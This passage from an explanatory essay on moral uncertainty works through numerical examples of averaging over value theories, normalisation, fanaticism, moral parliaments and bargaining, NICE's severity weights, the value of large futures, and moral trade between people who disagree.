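Suppose a council member divides her credence equally between hedonism and pluralism. She is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a cautious policy, which has a value of 4 on either theory, and a bold policy, which will have a value of 5 on whichever theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. According to My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold policy whatever she learns, because it will have the higher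 value on the theory she then finds more likely.

Now suppose hedonism is true. Given her credences, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support hedonism, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being cautious has a value of 4. If pluralism is true, the same calculation gives the same result. So before reading the argument, she can be certain that the cautious plan has better prospects, whichever theory is true. She doesn't need to compare a unit of value in hedonism with a unit in pluralism to see this.

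It is odd that her options depend on which argument she reads, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated example without this feature. He also shows that the problem affects several other methods that avoid comparing stakes across theories, including choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. He concludes that averaging might still be the best method, though he thinks any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary. The remaining possibility he mentions is that it is irrational to be unsure which moral theory is true. This would remove the problem, but it wouldn't help anybody who is unsure.

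### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Some philosophers think we don't need these methods. In their view, you should follow the true moral theory whether or not you believe it. If hedonism is true, the person in the two-good model ought to produce 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, despite her doubts about hedonism.

A credence of 0.25 in the value of beauty doesn't make beauty valuable. If hedonism is true, a hedged plan that gives up some pleasure for beauty leads to a worse world. The averaged objective *x + 0.25y*, where *x* is pleasure and *y* is beauty, can guide someone who doesn't know how good the possible worlds are, but it doesn't describe how good any of them is. So uncertainty can be a reason to act partly as if beauty counted, but not a reason to believe that it does.

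Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that a person does nothing wrong by ignoring such a guide, because there is "no wrong of moral recklessness". He argues that people who tried to avoid such recklessness would need an unattractive motive that philosophers call moral fetishism. They would care about doing the right thing as such, instead of about what makes acts right, such as helping people in need.

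MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both. Someone who becomes convinced that an act is wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong, and someone only half convinced can start to care a little. A council member who suspects that the forest has value of its own can therefore care somewhat about the forest itself, and doesn't have to treat saving it as insurance against being in the wrong.

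In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, Harman (2015) objects that moral caution would excuse too much. In her opening case, an agent is 90% sure that an act is required but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is deeply wrong. If the act is required, failing to do it would be only a minor wrong. Harman argues that the agent should do the act if it is in fact required, even though not doing it seems safer. She thinks that if people's moral beliefs could change what they ought to do in this way, those who do terrible things because of false moral beliefs would not be to blame.

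A person may choose sensibly given her credences and still be at fault for having them, which is a good reason not to treat expected choiceworthiness as a test of blame. But someone deciding what to do isn't usually asking whether other people could blame her. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, suggests that she can use a theory of moral uncertainty to work out what would count as her best try at doing what she really has reason to do. In Susan's case, it is hard to see how giving all the medicine to one patient could be her best try.

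Hedden (2016) argues in *Does mite make right?* that uncertainty about facts is importantly different from uncertainty about value. We cannot discover some facts, so we need advice that doesn't depend on them. But anyone who thinks hard enough can in principle discover moral truths, and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

Mathematical truths are also accessible in principle, but people still have to make decisions before they have worked them out. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for it, even though the answer is fixed and a computer could find it. A council member who has to vote on the forest next week is in a worse position, because she can't use a computer to find out whether the forest has value of its own.

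## How should the stakes of rival value theories be compared?

Averaging over theories makes sense only if a point is worth the same in every theory. If one pluralist values a forest at 50 points and another values it at 500, the second may think the forest matters more, or may just be using smaller units.

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and the theories may not contain enough information to solve it. Suppose a theory ranks a museum for certain equally with a 50% chance of a hospital. If getting neither is worth 0, the museum is worth half as much as the hospital on that theory. But multiplying all the theory's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks any outcomes or gambles. Some sceptics conclude that it is meaningless to ask whether a unit of value in one theory is larger than a unit in another.

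### A shared unit of welfare

Welfarism and pluralism seem to agree about the value of welfare and disagree only about whether other goods count too. A natural way to compare their stakes is therefore to set their scales so that curing a headache has the same value on both.

Suppose a city can build a hospital, a museum, or a smaller version of each, and a council member has a credence of 0.6 in welfarism and 0.4 in pluralism. The museum gives its visitors 2 units of welfare, and a pluralist adds 12 for the art and knowledge it preserves. Building the two smaller versions gives 7 units of welfare, and a pluralist adds 6.

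| | Welfarism (0.6) | Pluralism (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Museum | 2 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Split | 7 | 13 | 9.4 |

MacAskill and colleagues defend comparing value across theories by considering two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Both can value a world of 100 humans at 100. If we add 800 animals, the world is still worth 100 on the first theory, but it is worth 500 on the second if that theory values each animal half as much as a human. Someone who moved from the first theory to the second would naturally say that the world contained more value than she had thought.

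But a pluralist could instead hold that welfare is a smaller share of a fixed total. Perhaps she used to think that happiness made up all of the world's value, and now thinks that beauty and knowledge make up half of it. We should then halve the pluralist's scores, to 5 for the hospital, 7 for the museum and 6.5 for the split. The hospital now wins more easily, by 8 to 6.8 for the split. In the two-good model, someone with a credence of 0.25 in pluralism would produce 1.32 units of beauty instead of 2. So even if the one-sided argument shows that beauty deserves some weight, how much it deserves depends on how we scale the theories' values against each other.

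MacAskill and colleagues argue that the total amount of value can't always be the same across theories. They imagine a man, Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people matter, and finally that his own happiness does. He seems to believe in less and less value. If the total were fixed, he would have to think his own happiness more important each time he gave up on something else, until the last step, when all the value would vanish at once.

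This shows only that the total can change. MacAskill and colleagues accept that two theories can recommend the same option in every choice and still differ in how much everything matters. Full-strength pluralism and halved pluralism are therefore separate theories, and a person can divide her credence between them. They suggest changing one's beliefs as little as the new argument requires. If Moore's unseen sunsets convinced the council member that beauty has value, she has no reason to think pain matters less than before, so she should use the shared unit. If she decided instead that much of what she had admired in happy lives was really knowledge, the fixed total fits better.

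Dividing credence between versions can make the result depend on the unit she uses, though, even when her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she thinks a pluralist unit is equally likely to be worth half a welfarist unit or three welfarist units. The average is 1.75, which makes the split slightly better than the hospital (13.3 against 13). But if she measures everything in pluralist units, a welfarist unit is worth either 2 or 1/3, for an average of about 1.17, and the hospital wins by 11 to 10.1. To choose between these calculations, she needs a measure that keeps its meaning whichever theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues think there is one, because they think value is like mass, and we can make sense of a world where everything is twice as heavy. Even if they are right, she has to rely on intuition to place each theory on that scale.

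A shared good can also fail to settle how theories compare when there are more than two of them. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argued that the contents of theories should determine how we compare them. MacAskill and colleagues test his approach on someone who takes three theories seriously. The first counts pleasure and knowledge as equally valuable per unit, and the second does the same for knowledge and beauty. The third counts beauty and pleasure, with a unit of beauty worth two units of pleasure. If knowledge and beauty are each worth the same in every theory that includes them, pleasure must be worth half as much in the third theory as in the first. Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value across theories unless the person has some belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the comparisons that sceptics doubt. The conflict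 doesn't arise when only welfarism and pluralism are being compared.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Some theories have no obvious unit in common, even when they value the same thing. Utilitarians and prioritarians both think that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that one saved life can't serve as their common unit. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. For a 64-year-old, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. So a prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

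For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same spread. For each theory, we subtract the average score from every option's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. Then we weight the results by credence as before.

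In the hospital example, welfarism's scores average 6.33, with a standard deviation of 3.30, and pluralism's average 12.33, with a standard deviation of 1.70.

| | Welfarism (0.6) | Pluralism (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1.11 | −1.37 | 0.12 |
| Museum | −1.31 | 0.98 | −0.40 |
| Split | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The split is now the best option. On the shared scale, the gap between the best and worst options was 8 for welfarism and 4 for pluralism. Normalising nearly doubles pluralism's differences relative to welfarism's, and multiplying them by any factor between 1.5 and 7.5 makes the split best.

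Normalising is meant to give each theory influence in proportion to one's credence in it. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice. MacAskill and colleagues show that the standard deviation of a theory's scores measures how far it is from this indifference, so theories with equal standard deviations have equal influence before they are weighted by credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed making the gap between the best and worst options' scores the same for every theory, but that gives too much influence to a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other.

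Variance normalisation shouldn't be used every time theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues say that it doesn't measure how much is really at stake on each theory. If the council member thinks that welfarism and pluralism agree about the value of curing the sick, she already has a common scale and should build the hospital. Normalising would treat the pluralist as caring nearly twice as much about a patient's pain as the welfarist does, only because the pluralist thinks the three buildings are closer in value.

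The result also depends on which options we include. Suppose the city could also spend nothing, which both theories value at 0. Nobody would choose that, but including it spreads out pluralism's scores much more than welfarism's. The hospital's weighted average becomes 0.85 and the split's 0.61, so the hospital now wins. We could avoid this by normalising over every conceivable option, but nobody knows how to calculate that. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over only the available options and accept that irrelevant ones can change the answer.

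### When one theory takes over

A common scale can let one theory dominate. In the two-good model, suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in hedonism and 0.25 in a theory that values a unit of beauty at 100 times a unit of happiness. Her expected objective is

0.75*x* + 0.25(*x* + 100*y*) = *x* + 25*y*.

The best plan is to produce 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness, even though she is 75% confident that the resulting world is worth nothing.

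The same thing can happen when the credence is tiny rather than 0.25. All the happiness is given up whenever the credence multiplied by the value of beauty is at least 19. A one-in-a-million credence is enough if the theory values beauty at 19 million times happiness. This is fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines the choice because of the enormous value at stake if it is true.

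Some theories imply even higher stakes. The most obvious way to represent Ross's ranking of virtue over pleasure on a common scale is to give virtue infinite value. Anyone with any credence in Ross's view would then have to put virtue before pleasure in every choice. If she also had some credence in a theory on which the same choice was infinitely bad, the average value across theories would be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that such theories may only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. We could then normalise these theories as we would any other incomparable theory, which would limit their influence.

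One reply to theories with large but finite stakes is to put a bound on value. Suppose that, on the theory that favours beauty, no world can be worth more than 10. Then 0.06 units of beauty reach the bound, and the best plan includes 4.24 units of happiness. A bound that took effect more gradually would give a less extreme result. But bounds have strange consequences. If the bound applies to all of history, the importance of saving a painting today could depend on how many masterpieces the ancients produced. Near the bound, even enormous improvements count for almost nothing. A person may also have some credence in an unbounded theory.

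Another reply is to ignore theories whose credence falls below some threshold, such as one in a million. This does not help with the theory that has a credence of 0.25. It also has the same problem as My Favourite Theory, since we could exclude any view by dividing it into enough slightly different versions that each falls below the threshold. Giving these theories a credence of exactly zero is not reasonable either. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, even if everyone whose judgement one respects came to accept the theory.

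Fanaticism is also hard to avoid for a more general reason. Imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of success than the one before but a vastly larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a minuscule chance of something astronomically good. Someone who won't choose the last gamble must either reject one of the steps, however large the increase in the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Nick Beckstead made a similar argument about ordinary risks, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) applies the point to moral uncertainty.

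MacAskill and colleagues don't think fanaticism shows that theories are incomparable, because the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The stakes were so high that this unlikely hypothesis would have dominated any calculation made before physicists had checked it, but that was no reason to treat the end of the world as less bad. MacAskill and colleagues expect the same solution to work for uncertainty about facts and about value, though they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one.

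### Letting the theories negotiate

We might avoid both problems by treating theories as parties with different interests. Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and later described it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right (Bostrom 2009). In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

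In the hospital example, 60 delegates represent welfarism and 40 represent pluralism. If they can't agree, they expect a 60% chance of the hospital and a 40% chance of the museum. By the welfarists' scores, this gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the split is worth 7. By the pluralists' scores, the gamble is worth 11.6 and the split 13. Both groups do better by voting for the split, and we never had to compare a welfarist point with a pluralist one.

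A smaller minority gets less. If pluralism has only 10 delegates, the gamble is worth 9.2 to the welfarists, so they refuse the split and the hospital wins outright. But if somebody proposes a hospital with a small gallery, worth 9.5 to the welfarists and 11 to the pluralists, both groups gain by agreeing. The gamble is worth only 10.4 to the pluralists. The pluralists might also trade their votes on roads and schools for a forest that matters more to them. So in a parliament, a good with little support gets protected mainly when the majority gives up little to protect it, or when its supporters have something to trade.

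Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from economics instead of votes. They start from a disagreement point, which is each theory's score if bargaining fails. For each option, they take its gain over that point on each theory, raise each gain to the power of one's credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The best option has the highest product. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten changes all the products by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking.

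If failed bargaining gives each theory its worst available result, the disagreement point is 2 for welfarism and 10 for pluralism. The split then scores (7 − 2)^0.6 × (13 − 10)^0.4 = 4.08, while the hospital and the museum both score 0 because each leaves one theory with no gain. But if the city spends nothing when bargaining fails, the hospital beats the split by 10 to 8.97. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely compelling way to choose the disagreement point. This is a serious weakness, because the method is meant to remove an arbitrary choice of scale.

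The method resists fanaticism fairly well. If the theory that values beauty at 100 times happiness is included, and the disagreement point contains neither good, the method recommends about 3.8 units of happiness and 2.7 of beauty. Raising the ratio from 100 to a million hardly changes this. The method isn't completely immune, because a theory with low credence can still prevail if failing to agree would be far worse by its rival's standards.

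Bargaining can also explain why people like to divide their money. Suppose each pound given to museums does as much good as the last, and likewise for hospitals. If each theory's worst result is the disagreement point, a cause supported by 10% of one's credence gets 10% of the budget. Averaging would give the whole budget to one cause, except in a tie. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explored a version of bargaining that begins by giving each theory resources in proportion to credence. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a new bargaining method that supports proportional splitting, and notes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

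Proportional splitting protects minority goods more reliably than a parliament does, but it can ignore how much those goods matter. If the shares depend only on credence, a theory that considers museums slightly better than hospitals gets as much for museums as one that considers them vastly better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different worry about their own method, which treats giving museums 10% of the budget and holding a lottery with a 10% chance that they get everything as equally good. People who like to divide their donations would usually be unhappy with the lottery.

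Their method can also give different advice depending on how we group decisions. Suppose a council member is equally confident in welfarism and pluralism, and has to choose a site for an ambulance station and decide whether to demolish an old bridge. The theories disagree about both, but the site matters far more on welfarism and the bridge far more on pluralism. If she bargains over each decision separately, she may have to toss a coin for each. If she combines them, she can follow welfarism on the site and pluralism on the bridge. Averaging gives the same advice either way, as long as the two decisions don't affect each other. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of averaging is better than bargaining.

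The hospital example gives another reason. On the shared scale, replacing the hospital with the split loses 3 units if welfarism is true and gains 3 if pluralism is true. The council member thinks welfarism is more likely, so she should expect the change to make things worse. The parliament recommends it anyway, because it does not use her belief that the possible loss and gain are the same size.

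## How much would the extra goods change what we should do?

Utilitarians often reassure people who can't settle which goods count that the answer may make little difference in practice. They point out that pluralists care about welfare too, and that a moderate pluralist gives it most of the weight. If a wildfire threatens both a village and an ancient wood, she will save the villagers first. Like a hedonist, she puts relieving severe suffering and saving lives at or near the top of her priorities.

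Something similar holds for equality and desert. Utilitarians usually want money to go to the same people as egalitarians do, because it does more good for the poor. Hardly any of the people we can help most cheaply, such as children at risk of malaria, have done anything to deserve less help.

### Choices within a budget

This argument is most convincing when one option produces far more welfare than the other. Suppose a donor can give to a health charity, which would produce 100 units of welfare, or to a museum, which would produce 1. A pluralist will choose the museum only if her gift would add more than 99 units of non-welfare value, and few pluralists value a museum that highly. But if the choice is between the museum and a theatre that would produce 1.2 units of welfare, she will choose the museum as long as its non-welfare value is more than 0.2 units higher than the theatre's.

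Most people who spend money on nature or art face choices of the second kind. The head of a conservation agency can't spend its budget on malaria nets. Suppose she can protect either a wood on the edge of a city, which gives walkers 30 units of welfare, or a remote bog that took 8,000 years to form, which gives its few visitors 10. If she thinks the bog itself is worth 25 units more than the wood itself, she will protect the bog, but a welfarist in her job would protect the wood. They might still agree that the money would be better spent on a hospital. An arts council faces a similar choice between subsidising popular musicals and recording the last performers of a dying tradition.

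Somebody also has to decide how large these budgets should be. If moderate pluralists agree with utilitarians about the best use of money, they should apparently want to move a lot of it from museums and nature reserves to health care, especially in poor countries. Many would resist this, and one way they could is by arguing that museums, like ancient forests, matter more as they get scarcer. They could then agree with utilitarians about where the next pound should go without agreeing that all the money should go there.

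### Extra weight for severe illness

Health services have to weigh one person's gain against another's even when health is the only good they count. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which new treatments to fund. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. NICE normally looks for a cost of no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. Regulations that the UK government (2026) laid before Parliament in March now give ministers the power to set this threshold.

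Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions. Wailoo (2024) explains how this works in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*. We estimate how many QALYs patients can expect over the rest of their lives under current care, and compare this with what people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect. Both estimates discount later years at 3.5% a year. The difference can put patients into a higher band in either of two ways.

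| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. For example, suppose patients can expect only 0.6 more QALYs when they would otherwise have 15. They lose 14.4 QALYs, which gives a weight of 1.2. But that is 96% of their future QALYs, which gives a weight of 1.7, so NICE uses 1.7.

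Suppose two new drugs would each cost £2 million. One treats these patients, and the other treats a milder condition.

| | Severe condition | Milder condition |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 40 | 50 |
| Cost per QALY | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| Weight | 1.7 | 1 |
| Weighted QALYs | 68 | 50 |
| Cost per weighted QALY | £29,400 | £40,000 |

Only the drug for the severe condition falls within NICE's range, although the other drug would produce more health for the same money. Without the weights, both would be too expensive.

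Giving some QALYs extra weight can reduce total health. NICE points out that the money for a new drug has to come from existing budgets, so other patients may lose care. If that care produced one QALY for every £30,000, spending £2 million on the first drug would provide 40 QALYs but take away about 67. The weighted gain of 68 would be just enough to justify this, but total health would fall by about 27 QALYs. NICE doesn't know exactly which patients lose out. If some of them are severely ill too, their losses should also get extra weight, and the drug may no longer be worth funding.

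NICE's severity weight multiplies an improvement in somebody's health, so it has no effect if nobody's health improves, and it doesn't add a non-welfare good. This resembles prioritarianism, but NICE's measure of severity only roughly tracks how badly off people are. Two 40-year-olds with the same cancer get the same weight even if one was healthy until now and the other has been in pain since childhood, because the formula ignores past health. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives would favour the one who has been in pain. Now suppose a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old can each expect one more QALY, but would have had 23 and 4 without their illness. The 20-year-old gets a weight of 1.7 and the 85-year-old a weight of 1, although a prioritarian who looked only at the future would treat them alike.

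NICE also didn't derive the weights from a theory of value. It designed the scheme to displace no more care than the one it replaced, which had given extra weight to life-extending treatments for people close to death. NICE cites evidence that people in the UK place a high value on treating the most severe diseases, but it says more research is needed on how much extra weight they would give. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) mentions a larger study of people's preferences that could inform the weights. Such surveys can show what people want, but if people discount gains that already take diminishing returns into account, as Greene and Baron suspected, their answers may not reliably show how much severity matters.

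Reweighting health gains probably changes only a small share of NICE's decisions. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year. It expected the recent rise in its threshold to add only three to five more, even though the rise applies to every standard appraisal. This supports the utilitarians' claim that moderate differences in weight usually don't change the choice. But the exceptions still matter. One of NICE's examples of its new approach is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which was for about 1,700 people.

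### Very large futures

In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note that rival theories of welfare give similar advice at present because money, education and health help people on almost any theory. But a very advanced civilisation would have many more options, and the theories could recommend completely different ones.

Whether non-welfare goods matter much in such a future depends partly on how their value grows. Suppose that each unit of resources spent on people produces one unit of welfare, and that *s* units spent on beauty have a value of 100*s*/(*s* + 25). This value approaches 100 but never reaches it. The best plan is always to spend 25 units on beauty, for a value of 50, and the rest on people.

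| Resources | Value if all goes to welfare | Value of the best plan | Share lost by ignoring beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,025 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,025 | 0.0025% |

A rich enough society can ignore beauty and still get almost all the value available, though it would do slightly better to spend the 25 units.

But perhaps the limit applies to each planet separately, because every planet can have its own landscapes and art. If there are a billion planets with 100 units of resources each, ignoring beauty loses 20% of the value on each one. Even a much lower weight on beauty can then matter a lot. If beauty is worth only 36% as much as before, the best plan spends 5 units per planet on it, for a net gain of 1 unit of value per planet. Across a billion planets, that gain equals all the welfare on ten million of them.

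Pluralists and welfarists who agree about the wildfire could still disagree about what to do with most of the universe. On some environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to leave nearly all of it as a permanent nature reserve. On views that value a planet full of flourishing people above the barren rock it replaces, this would waste most of what we could achieve.

### One bad score

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that a future can seem wonderful and still fall far short of what was possible. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, with little suffering among animals and a restored natural world. They measure its value by comparing it with a gamble between the best future humanity could realistically achieve and extinction. If a 50% chance of each would be better than this utopia, then it is less than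 half as good as the best future.

They admit that this claim is unintuitive for such a pleasant world. One of their reasons for the claim is scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, even a civilisation that filled our whole galaxy would achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible.

Another reason is that a single flaw might spoil an otherwise good future. In their toy model, a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, and its value is the product of the scores. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only 0.066. If the five scores are independent and uniformly random, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

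These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the scores are independent. A society that thinks carefully enough to get one factor right will probably do better on the others too. If the five scores always matched, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high.

Multiplying is also more plausible for some factors than for others. If the people in a future felt nothing, their friendships and discoveries might be worth very little, so it makes sense to multiply by how much they feel. But a world of happy people without beauty is surely worth something. If the score for beauty ranges from 0.8 to 1, having no beauty removes only a fifth of the value. Many of the possible mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, such as having too few people or misunderstanding what makes a life go well, aren't about non-welfare goods, so a welfarist should worry about them as much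 as a pluralist should.

If value levels off, the common-sense utopia might already be close to the limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the future would then be fragile in a different way. Suppose good and bad things level off separately, at the same rate, and one star system full of happy people gets halfway to the limit on good. One star system full of misery then gets halfway to the limit on bad, so a civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with happy people and one with misery would lose at least half of its possible value. We can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then, if vast amounts of good and bad almost cancel out, adding one more happy star system could turn a future no better than extinction into one that gets halfway to the limit.

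Even if most futures fall far short of the best, it may be hard to improve them. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls doubt about whether we can do so "the strongest argument against" focusing on better futures instead of survival. A council choosing between a museum and a hospital knows roughly what each would do, but we may not know even that much about efforts to improve the future.

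### Trading with people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, suggest that a minority who want the best future might get much of it by bargaining with everyone else. This bargaining is between real people with votes and money, unlike the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament. So a person may have reason to protect a good even if she is certain it has no value.

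In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria cares most about the suffering of farm animals, and Paul cares about global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for the other's cause that they wouldn't otherwise have made, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

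A hedonist and a pluralist on a city council could make a similar deal. Suppose the council is considering two measures, and each needs both of their votes to pass.

| | Change in welfare | Change in non-welfare value | Total for the pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a forest | −5 | +50 | +45 |
| Cancel a museum extension to pay for vaccinations | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| **Both** | **+15** | **+20** | **+35** |

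The hedonist opposes protecting the forest and the pluralist opposes cancelling the extension, so if they vote separately, neither measure passes. If they agree to support both, the pluralist gains 35 units of value and the hedonist gains 15 units of welfare without having to value the forest itself.

The deal works only if the hedonist and the pluralist trust each other. Once the vaccinations are safely under way, the hedonist could increase welfare by voting against the forest. Ord notes that, under most forms of consequentialism, she should break the deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation wouldn't suffer. A pluralist who foresees this won't agree to the deal, so the hedonist should want a way to bind herself. She could vote for the forest first, or put money in escrow that she forfeits if she breaks her word. Victoria would find it harder to know whether Paul is eating meat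 when she isn't there, though she could call off their deal if she found out that he was.

Ord thinks it is even harder to know what the other person would have done without the deal. Suppose the pluralist actually thinks cancelling the museum extension would lose only 12 units of non-welfare value. The vaccinations are then worth 8 more to her than the extension, so she would have voted for them anyway, and the hedonist gives up 5 units of welfare for nothing. The pluralist has an incentive not to mention this. The problem is likely to arise often between hedonists and moderate pluralists, because moderate pluralists already want much of what hedonists would trade for, which also leaves the two sides less to gain by trading.

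Opponents can avoid part of this problem when each is clearly about to spend money against the other. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both think does good. The blogger jefftk points out in *Counterfactual Trust* that giving to a charity supported by people with very different values may free up other donors' money for things you oppose. If Oxfam then needs less from another donor, that donor might give more to the gun-rights charity, and Christopher could end up worse off by his own standards.

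Moral trade can also give people a reason to behave badly. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a landowner with no use for timber might threaten to fell an ancient wood because he knows pluralists will pay to save it. Ord replies that people would stop offering such trades if they thought the offers made things worse overall. That may not help once the landowner has made his threat, because refusing to pay could mean losing the wood. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains from trade, or even leave the world worse than if no one had bargained.
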